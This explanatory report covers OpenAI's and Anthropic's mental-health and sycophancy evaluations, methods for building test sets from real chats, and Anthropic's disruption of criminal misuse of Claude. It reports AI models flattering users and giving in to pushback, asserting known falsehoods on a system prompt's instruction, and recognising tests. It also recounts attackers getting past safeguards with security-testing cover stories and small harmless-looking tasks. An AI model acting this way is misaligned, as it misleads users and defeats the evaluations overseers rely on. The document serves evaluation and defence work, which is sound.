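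The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a wrong note could make ChatGPT treat a healthy person as suicidal or fail to recognize someone who is. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, which suggests that the notes rarely make those replies worse. The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, not emotional attachment, which also builds up over weeks of separate conversations.

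### How the newer system cards report the tests

By 2026 the original tests had become too easy, and OpenAI switched to testing models in conversations with a simulated user. The score is the share of all the model's messages that do not break the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives these scores for its larger models.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
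|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.753 | 0.857 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.856 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking in all three areas. Sol recovered on mental health and largely on emotional reliance, but scored even lower than GPT-5.5 on self-harm. The Instant models' self-harm scores also fell, though by less. OpenAI reported 0.976 for GPT-5.2, 0.924 for GPT-5.3 and 0.913 for GPT-5.5, and called the last two largely comparable.

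Counting messages is poorly suited to measuring the failure that OpenAI admitted in August 2025. If a model gives nineteen good replies and then explains a method of suicide in the twentieth, the conversation scores 0.95. A model could also score 0.95 by replying well throughout nineteen conversations and badly throughout a twentieth. A second score, for the share of conversations with no bad replies, would distinguish the two cases.

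The July card also uses Williams and colleagues' replay method to forecast that, in ordinary use, disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of the model's turns. Both rates are higher than the 0.01% of messages that OpenAI estimated in October 2025 to show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two sets of figures cannot measure the same thing. The newer category may be broader, people's use may have changed, or the automatic labels may include many false alarms. OpenAI cautions that the labels can be imprecise for rare behaviour.

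In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had improved on Sol in all three areas of the simulated-user test. OpenAI had added conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, and ran them with and without safety information from earlier chats. It also tested emotional reliance and self-harm separately for users under 18, against stricter standards.

These tests mostly check whether a reply broke a rule. The blogger thezvi made this objection to GPT 5.5's card in *GPT 5.5*. A reply can follow the rules and still be of little use to somebody in trouble. In October, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research that found chatbots are good at recognising distress but frequently fail to refer people to help.

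In August 2026 Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published an independent test of 77 variants of models from several companies, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real people seek mental-health support from their chatbots, which made the simulated users more realistic. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but sometimes still struggle when suicide comes up in role-play or creative writing. This supports OpenAI's claim of progress in the clear cases, but models are still weaker when they have to judge whether a user is only writing fiction.

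OpenAI has since widened what it measures. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, have sections for this test and for the simulated users. Outsiders can use the open test to check new models, but they still cannot check the 65% to 80% reduction of October 2025, which rests on private conversations and on counts that OpenAI did not publish with it.

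## Relationship advice at Anthropic: from a usage study to retraining

Anthropic's study of April 2026 started from a random sample of ordinary conversations, whereas OpenAI had built its new tests around users in crisis. The study dealt with sycophancy, the fault that had led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update a year earlier. It led Anthropic to change how it trained two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

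Anthropic already knew that people sought interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling and companionship from Claude, which it had not designed for emotional support. It had examined such conversations in June 2025. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations, measured how often Claude undermined people's own judgment and found that the potential for this seemed to be growing. The April study added a breakdown of the advice by topic, which showed where Claude's replies were worst.

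### Finding the advice

The team sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from unique users. A classifier then picked out requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they should do. "Should I leave him?" would count, unlike a general question about divorce law. This left 37,657 conversations, or about 6% of the 639,000. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The other five domains were personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality.

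The 6% figure depends on that narrow definition and on who uses Claude. Guyot (2026) puts life advice at nearly 15% of ChatGPT conversations (*Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*).

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, graded the conversations for sycophancy based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. By that standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude sometimes agreed outright that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

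### Choosing by count or by rate

Anthropic decided to work on relationship advice, the topic with the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy but made up less than 5% of guidance conversations, about a third of the share for relationships, according to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026).

| Domain | Share of guidance conversations | Sycophancy rate | Sycophantic conversations in the sample |
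|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 12% | 25% | about 1,130 |
| Spirituality | about 4% | 38% | about 570 |
| Everything else | about 84% | about 5% | about 1,690 |
| Total | 100% | 9% | about 3,390 |

Relationship advice accounted for a third of the sycophantic conversations, twice as many as spirituality. Halving the rate of sycophancy in relationship advice would therefore prevent about as many sycophantic conversations as eliminating it from conversations about spirituality.

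The count is a good guide for a developer that can fix only one thing at a time, if a bad reply does about the same harm in every domain. The rate matters more to the individual user. Somebody who asks Claude about tarot cards is more likely to get a flattering answer than somebody who asks about a boyfriend, and that risk is no lower because few other people ask about tarot.

Ranking by count also puts new uses low on the list, because they start small. A new use could come last even if the model failed in most of those conversations. A developer could guard against this by also setting a maximum failure rate and addressing any topic that exceeds it, whatever its size.

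Neither measure reflects how much is at stake. ThePrint reports that Anthropic rated 94% of legal conversations as high-stakes or extremely high-stakes, along with 82% of those about parenting, 81% about health and 80% about money. If health conversations had the 5% sycophancy rate of the "everything else" row, there would be a little under half as many sycophantic conversations about health as about relationships. Health would then be the bigger problem if the average sycophantic conversation about it did just over twice as much harm. Anthropic's choice was a reasonable way to reduce the number of flattering replies, but it may not have been the best way to reduce harm.

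The retraining did not cover spirituality, which Anthropic hopes to work on later. When people asked for horoscopes or tarot readings, Claude sometimes gave them the predictions they wanted by "playing the character of fortune teller", in the words of Anthropic's report. This fault may be harder to define, because a tarot reading is a performance and some of the people who ask for one surely know that.

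### Does pushback explain the problem?

Anthropic's explanation was that users push back more in conversations about relationships (21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains) and that Claude is more often sycophantic when they do (18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without). The company thinks training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for the model to stay neutral when it has only one side of a story and the user objects to its answer.

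More frequent pushback explains very little of the gap. If pushback had the same effect in every domain, the expected rate for relationships would be 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9%, or 10.9%, but the actual rate was 25%. The same calculation for the other domains, with 15% pushback, gives 10.4%, so the additional pushback would raise the rate by only half a percentage point.

Part of the doubling from 9% to 18% comes from how the grader scored conversations. One criterion was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, which Claude can fail only if someone challenges it.

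The length of the conversations may matter more. Relationship conversations averaged 22 turns and parenting conversations fewer than seven, according to ThePrint, and every extra reply is another opportunity to flatter. If each reply had a 1.3% chance of being sycophantic, 25% of 22-turn conversations would contain at least one such reply, compared with about 9% of seven-turn conversations. Real conversations vary too much for this calculation to prove anything, but it shows that Claude could be sycophantic in a much larger share of relationship conversations without being more sycophantic per reply. Comparing conversations of equal length would show how much of the gap remains.

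The other part of Anthropic's explanation, that users tell only one side of the story, could account for some of the rest. Unlike most questions about mortgages, requests for relationship advice nearly always concern someone who isn't there to answer.

Conversations with pushback went wrong twice as often as others, so they were a sensible place to look for situations that Claude handled badly. Anthropic could choose its training material this way without a complete explanation.

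### Training on invented quarrels

The team identified how people pushed back before Claude gave in, such as by criticising its first assessment or supplying large amounts of one-sided detail. It then used these patterns to write invented conversations for training. Claude wrote two responses to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from the model.

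Suppose a woman says her boyfriend ignored her messages all weekend. Claude suggests several possible reasons, and she accuses it of defending him. In one response, Claude apologises and calls the boyfriend manipulative. In the other, it acknowledges that she is hurt but says it still can't tell from her account why he was silent. The second response should get the higher grade, and this kind of training generally makes the model more likely to write replies like it. Because both responses answer the same scenario, a difference in their grades reflects what Claude wrote, not how difficult the situation was.

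These grades depend on a written standard, whereas the thumbs-up signal behind OpenAI's GPT-4o update depended on whether the user was pleased. But another copy of Claude interprets the standard, so the training can reinforce that copy's mistakes.

### A test that starts in the middle

The team returned to real conversations to find out whether the new models were better. People who click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply share the conversation with Anthropic, and ThePrint reports that the study used 100,000 such conversations from March and April. The team used its privacy-preserving tool to find conversations about personal guidance in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic.

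Anthropic then tested the new model with prefilling, which meant giving it part of an old conversation as though it had written Claude's side and having a grader judge what it wrote next. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so a model that appears to have taken the user's side three times is less likely to disagree the next time. Anthropic calls this a stress test because it deliberately makes the task hard.

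Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship advice. Mythos Preview was also significantly less sycophantic, and both models improved across personal guidance as a whole. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth on its answer after the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Another user asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from their writing. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information.

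The stress test measures how well a model recovers after another model has started the conversation badly. In ordinary use, Opus 4.7 also writes the first reply, and it may never take the user's side too eagerly. Its stress-test score therefore cannot be compared with the 25% from the usage study, and halving the score does not mean that the 25% fell by half. Measuring how the 25% changed would require a new random sample of conversations with Opus 4.7. Like OpenAI's tests from October 2025, the stress test also favours new models, because it consists of conversations in which older ones failed.

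### How much credit the new training deserves

Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the synthetic scenarios contributed, because many things change from one generation of models to the next. A direct way to find out would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training included the scenarios, and run both through the stress test. That would be expensive with a model as large as Opus, but a smaller model could give some indication.

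The fall in sycophancy outside relationships may not have come from the training scenarios. Anthropic describes it as generalisation, meaning that learning to be franker about relationships also made Claude franker about subjects such as business plans. But an unrelated change that made the model less sycophantic everywhere would produce the same result. A much larger fall for relationships than for other topics would be better evidence that the scenarios were responsible.

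Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, but the usage sample ran through March and April. Most of April's conversations therefore came too late to influence that model, and the team presumably based its scenarios on earlier ones. If it also took scenarios from the conversations it later used for the stress test, the new models were in effect trained on the test material. Using separate sets of conversations for the scenarios and the test would rule this out.

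Claude models graded both the training responses and the conversations in the study, so the same error could affect both. For example, if the models miss polite, well-written flattery, training will not remove it and the test will not detect it. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of the grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. A larger check by people outside the company would be useful, especially since clinicians found a smaller improvement in ChatGPT than OpenAI's automated tests did.

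Like Claude, a human grader would still have only one partner's account. Sometimes the boyfriend really is manipulative. A model that learns never to agree with that claim may fail someone who needs to hear that they are being mistreated, and a test that measures only excessive agreement will not detect this failure.

People who click the feedback button are not typical users. They have probably had a stronger reaction than most, whether delighted or annoyed. The stress test is less likely to include people who quietly accept a flattering answer and act on it, and they may be the most at risk.

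Later results suggest that reducing flattery can make a model too negative. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. Measuring both faults together is sensible, because a model could get a perfect sycophancy score by disagreeing with everyone.

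### The promised tests

The April study also found people asking about immigration, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt. Some told Claude they were using AI because they could not see or afford a professional, so advice to consult one would be of little use to them. Anthropic wrote that Claude appropriately acknowledges its limits in these areas and recommends human help, but according to ThePrint, Claude did so in only 72% of very high-stakes conversations and 47% of guidance conversations overall.

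Sycophancy scores don't show whether such advice is safe, because a model can give the wrong dose of a medicine without any flattery. Anthropic therefore said it planned to create tests for high-stakes legal, parenting, health and financial guidance, with particular attention to people who have nobody else to ask. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the team page of the group behind the study, lists new evaluations among the results of the group's research.

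No such tests seem to have appeared publicly by early December 2026. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published four weeks after the study, shows no test of personal advice in the four areas. The card has sections on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and adherence to the constitution. Its Finance Agent, Legal Agent Benchmark and HealthBench Professional benchmarks measure skill at professional work, but a model that can draft a contract for a law firm may still give poor advice to a tenant who has left out half the facts.

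The later cards report on users' wellbeing in broader terms. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like earlier models, with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it largely addressed by changing the system prompt. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the wellbeing results as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. Its summary of these tests mentions child safety and mental health but not advice about law, money or parenting, though Anthropic may be testing such advice internally.

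In September, Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often obeyed system prompts that told it to assert things it knew to be false. Those prompts come from the business that sets up the chatbot, not from an upset user, so the result doesn't show that the model had become worse at relationship advice. But a stress test that used only pushback from users would miss this weakness.

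Newer models also seem to recognise tests more often. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. Tests built from real conversations, like the April stress test, may be harder to recognise than invented ones.

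### What people do with the advice

The transcripts don't show what users did afterward, including whether they left a partner. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of the conversations, users mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional. Anthropic concluded that people treat Claude as a "sounding board" rather than an oracle, since they often add details or dispute its analysis.

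Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, give reason to doubt that. They analysed 68,000 prompts from two public datasets and found that people increasingly asked AI to settle subjective personal questions for them between 2023 and 2026, with younger users doing so more. They found similar trends in 140,000 prompts donated by 52 volunteers, who were often unaware of how much they relied on AI this way and said they were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. A user who argues with Claude may also still depend on it, and keep pressing because they want its approval. If this kind of reliance is growing, a lower rate of sycophancy could still leave as many people as before acting on flattering advice.

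Anthropic suggested interviewing people after they had received guidance. Its *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) partly measures effects outside the chat. It compared the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users with their use of AI, and found that the time or effort people put into Claude generally mattered less than their attitude to using AI. This kind of comparison can't show whether the advice made anyone better or worse off, since people who are already unhappy may use AI differently.

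## Building a test set from real conversations

OpenAI's mental-health tests and Anthropic's stress test both consist of conversations that earlier models handled badly. A developer that has just noticed a use has no such collection and must build a test set from a usage cluster with a machine-written title.

Suppose the cluster consists of people asking how to manage an elderly parent's medicines. One writes "mum missed her morning pill can i give her 2 tonight". The safe answer depends on which pill she missed, and the user hasn't said.

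### The 2024 benchmarks

Academic groups worked out much of the procedure in 2024, though they wanted to rank models by ability, not safety. In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) reduced a million conversations from the public WildChat collection to 1,024 tasks. They dropped very short and very long messages, conversations of more than five turns, toxic content and near-duplicates, and kept one conversation per device. AI models rated the difficulty of the tasks, and the team discarded those that every model rated easy. The team sampled the rest to match the original mix of topics, and human reviewers removed nonsensical tasks. Two models wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for grading each task, and people reviewed the checklists.

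*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes BenchBuilder, software that first sorted 200,000 prompts into 4,000 topics. A model then scored each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and technical accuracy, for about $500 in total. The software discarded the low-scoring topics and took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

A safety team could copy these methods but would have to reverse some of the choices. Both groups removed toxic or offensive material, which a safety test may need. BenchBuilder also excluded every conversation with more than one turn, and its low-scoring topics included "Flirty Texting Strategies", which is close to the relationship advice in which Anthropic later found much flattery. Both groups validated their benchmarks against users' votes for the better answer. Such votes are a poor check on a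 safety test, because OpenAI's users preferred the GPT-4o update that the company had to withdraw.

### Finding 300 examples

The developer needs a written rule for what belongs in the test set, because a cluster's title is too vague to decide this. Two people who apply the rule to the same conversation should get the same result. For the medicine cluster, the rule might include any question about the dose, timing or combination of drugs for someone in the user's care, and exclude general questions such as what warfarin does.

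Some of the excluded conversations are worth keeping as a second test set, because a model can avoid giving dangerous advice by refusing every question about medicines. OpenAI reported both how safely GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests and how helpful it was with legitimate ones.

The next difficulty is that examples are rare. If 0.03% of messages belong to the cluster, a random sample needs about 1 million messages to yield 300 examples. A classifier can reduce the number of messages that need to be read. Suppose it catches 90% of the cluster and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would flag about 10,270 of the million messages, including 270 from the cluster. People or a stronger model could then sort through the flagged messages. The 30 examples it missed would probably include the most oddly worded ones, so the developer should also search for examples in other ways.

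If a model passes all 300 examples, and the trials are independent, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. For a test with no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. On a service with a billion messages a day, 300,000 of them in this cluster, a 1% failure rate in the cluster would mean 3,000 bad replies a day.

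The calculation assumes that the examples are independent. If 300 messages come from 20 anxious people who each asked 15 times, they provide much less information than 300 independent ones, which is a good reason to copy the WildBench rule of one conversation per device. Small sets also make it hard to compare models. If a new model halved the failure rate from 2% to 1%, the number of failures would drop from about six to three, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

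### Consent and personal details

A developer may not be free to use every conversation it holds. For their replay study, Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, and software removed account identifiers and other identifying information before testing. People with embarrassing problems are probably more likely to use temporary chats or opt out, so the most sensitive uses may have the smallest samples.

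Removing personal details can also spoil a test. If a user mentions that their mother is 84 and has kidney disease, deleting those facts may change the right answer. It is better to replace details that don't affect the answer, such as names and towns, and to keep the medical facts or change them only slightly. The developer can run the same model on some of the original messages and their rewritten versions to see whether the edits changed its behaviour.

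Outside researchers usually cannot get private conversations. They can use WildChat because its users agreed to have their conversations published in exchange for free access to ChatGPT, but users who knew this may have avoided sensitive subjects.

### The standard and the grader

People who know the subject have to decide what a good answer is. For the missed pill, a pharmacist might require the reply to ask which drug it was, warn against doubling the dose in the meantime and explain whom to call. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), has a separate list of criteria for each conversation. Long answers tend to score higher on lists like these because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI now deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters.

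A simple safe-or-unsafe rating may be too crude for harm that builds up gradually. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) grades several kinds of risk separately, including playing down symptoms and feeding a user's constant need for reassurance.

The developer then has to check the grader's judgments against those of human annotators. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark in which users clarify what they meant, takes its safety rubric from earlier research. In that research, GPT-4o graded 150 conversations with the rubric and agreed with human annotators 79.3% of the time. The benchmark uses GPT-5.2 as its grader, which may well be a better judge, but the 79.3% figure applies only to GPT-4o.

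A grader's overall agreement with people is misleading when failures are rare. If 1% of replies are bad, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 99% of the time. A grader that catches most bad replies but wrongly fails 2% of good ones would report a failure rate of about 3% rather than 1%. The check should therefore include plenty of bad replies and count missed failures and false alarms separately. When the model seems to fail only a handful of times, staff can read those replies themselves.

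### Replaying conversations with a new model

In December 2025 Williams and colleagues first described OpenAI's replay method, under the name "production evaluations". A new model writes the next reply in real conversations. An automated auditor searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet named, and graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds. After release, OpenAI can run the same graders on real traffic to see how accurate its forecast was. A developer could use this method on a single cluster by sampling conversations only from it.

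The method can reveal faults that the original conversations did not contain, because the new model can introduce them. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. In a retrospective test, the auditor found this behavior in the replayed conversations, so OpenAI could have caught it before release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. But across all 20 categories, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that replay beat assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Replay did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half. A developer with a new cluster can get both estimates by grading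 the old model's original replies as well as the new model's.

Outsiders can replay public conversations, but the results are less accurate. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for faults connected with tools and long tasks than for other faults. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

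Comparing companies this way has another problem, because a replayed conversation still contains the original model's replies. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how likely models were to mistake conversations for tests. This likelihood depended on which company's model had written the earlier replies, even after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model judging them.

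Replay is also harder when the model can take actions such as booking appointments or editing files, because letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to records of the original session and a copy of the code. A model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the imitating model lacked the records and code, the figure was only 11.6%.

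### Ordinary conversations and hard ones

A representative set is a random sample of real use, which developers use to estimate how often the model fails. An adversarial set contains prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failure. It helps developers find weaknesses and track whether they are fixing them.

GPT-5.2 Thinking failed 8.5% of the hard mental-health prompts in OpenAI's system card for that model, but only about 3.5 of every 100,000 of its real replies broke the same rules. This is partly because the second figure counts replies on every subject. The two measures can also move in different directions, as these results from Williams and colleagues show.

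| Category | Failures on hard prompts, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Failures per 100,000 real replies, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 3.9% to 6.7% | 88.7 to 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% to 2.9% | 24.9 to 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Violence | 9.1% to 16.9% | 11.4 to 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% to 1.3% | 5.0 to 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.8 to 4.6 |

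Neither model failed any of the hard prompts about extremism, so that test could not show the rise in real use. The size of the rise is uncertain because the GPT-5.2 figure is based on about two bad replies. Similarly, a model with a perfect score on non-violent wrongdoing still had 11.4 failures per 100,000 real replies.

OpenAI divides its gender bias test score by ten to estimate the rate in real use, because it chose prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic. No single divisor would work for the results in the table, since GPT-5.4's failure rate on hard prompts was about 60 times its real-use rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence.

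A representative set also cannot replace the hard prompts. At 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies, replaying 100,000 conversations would produce about four bad replies, too few to study what goes wrong or to tell whether new training helped. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues assumed that their auditor would need ten examples to recognise a new fault, so even with 700,000 conversations they could rule out only new faults more common than about 3 in 100,000.

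The most useful failure rate for a new cluster comes from a random sample of conversations in that cluster. If the model fails in 10% of them and the cluster makes up 0.03% of traffic, a random sample of 100,000 conversations from all traffic would contain only about 3 of these failures, too few to study.

### Exploring a small cluster

If a developer has only a dozen conversations, it can use targeted red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail at this one use. They might start with the message about the missed pill and change one thing at a time. The user could object to the first answer, name a blood thinner only in the sixth message, or turn out to be 14 and looking after her mother alone.

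Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this systematically in *SAFE-Teen* for teenagers seeking mental-health support. With clinicians' advice, they expanded 106 scenarios into 983 variants and ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. When the simulated teenager pushed back, failures to respect limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, unless the chatbot had instructions for dealing with teenagers. More than 80% of the chatbots got worse.

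Attacks can also be automated. OpenAI uses software that adjusts its attacks based on the model's answers, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt.

Invented test cases can expose faults that real ones don't. *SenWorld* (2026) generated 717 test cases for a smartphone assistant that had already passed a test built from real users' requests. The assistant failed eight of the generated cases, all involving call histories or text messages.

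### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users are appealing because they are cheap and reduce the need for private data (*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, 2025). *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that they can effectively replace human testers. But they tend to be easier to deal with than real people. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave simulators the tasks from 1,000 real conversations. The people wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while general-purpose models told to act as users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also revealed more about themselves and gave much more positive feedback.

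The politeness of simulated users can inflate test scores. In the customer-service tests in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, who volunteered the relevant facts and never became truly frustrated.

For the medicine cluster, the simulated users' extra information would matter more than their politeness. A simulated daughter would probably give the name of the drug, her mother's age and the time of the last dose, leaving the model nothing to ask. On HealthBench, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for missing information much less often than GPT-5.2. A test with talkative simulated users could easily miss that fault. Testers can instruct the simulator to be brief and leave out details, then compare its messages with real ones from the cluster.

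Simulations may still rank models correctly. Sheahan and Carroll compared a ranking based on replayed WildChat conversations with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. The researchers are unsure why, but suggest that both methods may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up. If so, synthetic conversations could show which of two models generally behaves better, but reveal little about rare, dangerous failures or how often users will encounter them.

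### Holding some back, and retiring the set

A test stops being informative once a model has trained on it. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 against malicious instructions hidden in its tools using some of the data it had trained the model on, and it acknowledges in the system card that these tests did not show how the model would handle new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used fixed tests of attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and half the prompts came from an automated attacker it had kept out of training. Lin and colleagues arranged for WildChat's publishers to withhold the WildBench tasks from the public dataset.

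Holding back examples from a small set leaves even fewer for testing. If the developer uses 200 of its 300 medicine conversations to improve the model and keeps 100 private for testing, a perfect score on those 100 shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3%.

Test sets also become less useful over time. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests for hidden instructions because recent models had nearly perfect scores, and it believes HealthBench is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. A set can also become outdated when people start using the system differently. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week with the same model than between models, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. They suggest sampling from the most recent traffic. The developer can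 regularly refresh the representative part of the set and keep running the old hard prompts, because a later model may start failing them again.

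## Criminal use of Claude: account bans, new classifiers and vetted access

A test set built from real messages is useful when users say what they want, but criminals often lie about what they want, and the model usually cannot check. Anthropic has responded by banning accounts, building classifiers that detect patterns of criminal behaviour, and reserving Claude's strongest cybersecurity abilities for vetted customers.

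### Two attacks disguised as security tests

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. In one month, the operation may have affected 17 or more organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal's standing instructions to Claude included a cover story about authorised security testing.

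According to Anthropic's summary, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the company banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. It then built a classifier for this type of activity and added another detection method. It also gave partners and the authorities technical indicators, which are traces, such as internet addresses, that organisations can look for in their own records. The company did not say how it first noticed the criminal or how many accounts it banned. The attacks on the 17 victims took place within one month, so they had probably gone on for weeks before the ban.

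The second case was espionage, which Anthropic attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

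Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity went on for so long. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping an early-warning system. Anthropic has not said how long the group had been active before the investigation. In its November report, it did not give the number of accounts, name the victims or publish indicators of compromise.

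Such disguises could also work against a clustering tool like Clio, because a model that summarises a conversation with someone posing as a security tester may well group it with real security tests. The pattern of activity over days was harder to disguise than any single request.

Both attacks already broke Anthropic's rules, so the company mainly needed better enforcement. It said only that the espionage case would inform its policies on cyber harm.

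### Stolen keys and thousands of accounts

The newest report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include propaganda, fraud and attempts to copy Claude's abilities, as well as break-ins.

| Operation | Scale | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage linked to Russia | more than 20 organisations targeted | number not given |
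| Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two students | about 50 organisations targeted | number not given |
| One French-speaking political hacker | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | stolen customer keys |
| One person in Bangladesh producing fake news | at least 300 false stories | 29 |
| Alibaba, using Claude's reasoning to train its own models | over 151 million exchanges | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |

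The political hacker worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the model. In another case, an attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks. Banning the account is a poor remedy in such cases, because it belongs to a legitimate customer and the attacker's requests are mixed in with the customer's own.

Anthropic found many of these operations through its own monitoring, but some leads came from outside. Researchers at INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner told the company about a Russian-speaking user who was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. In 2025, public reporting had led it to accounts that North Koreans were using to get and keep remote jobs under false identities.

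After the bans, Anthropic built detectors based on how each group worked, so it could recognise the group under a new name. It also published many of the indicators, which it had not done for the 2025 espionage case.

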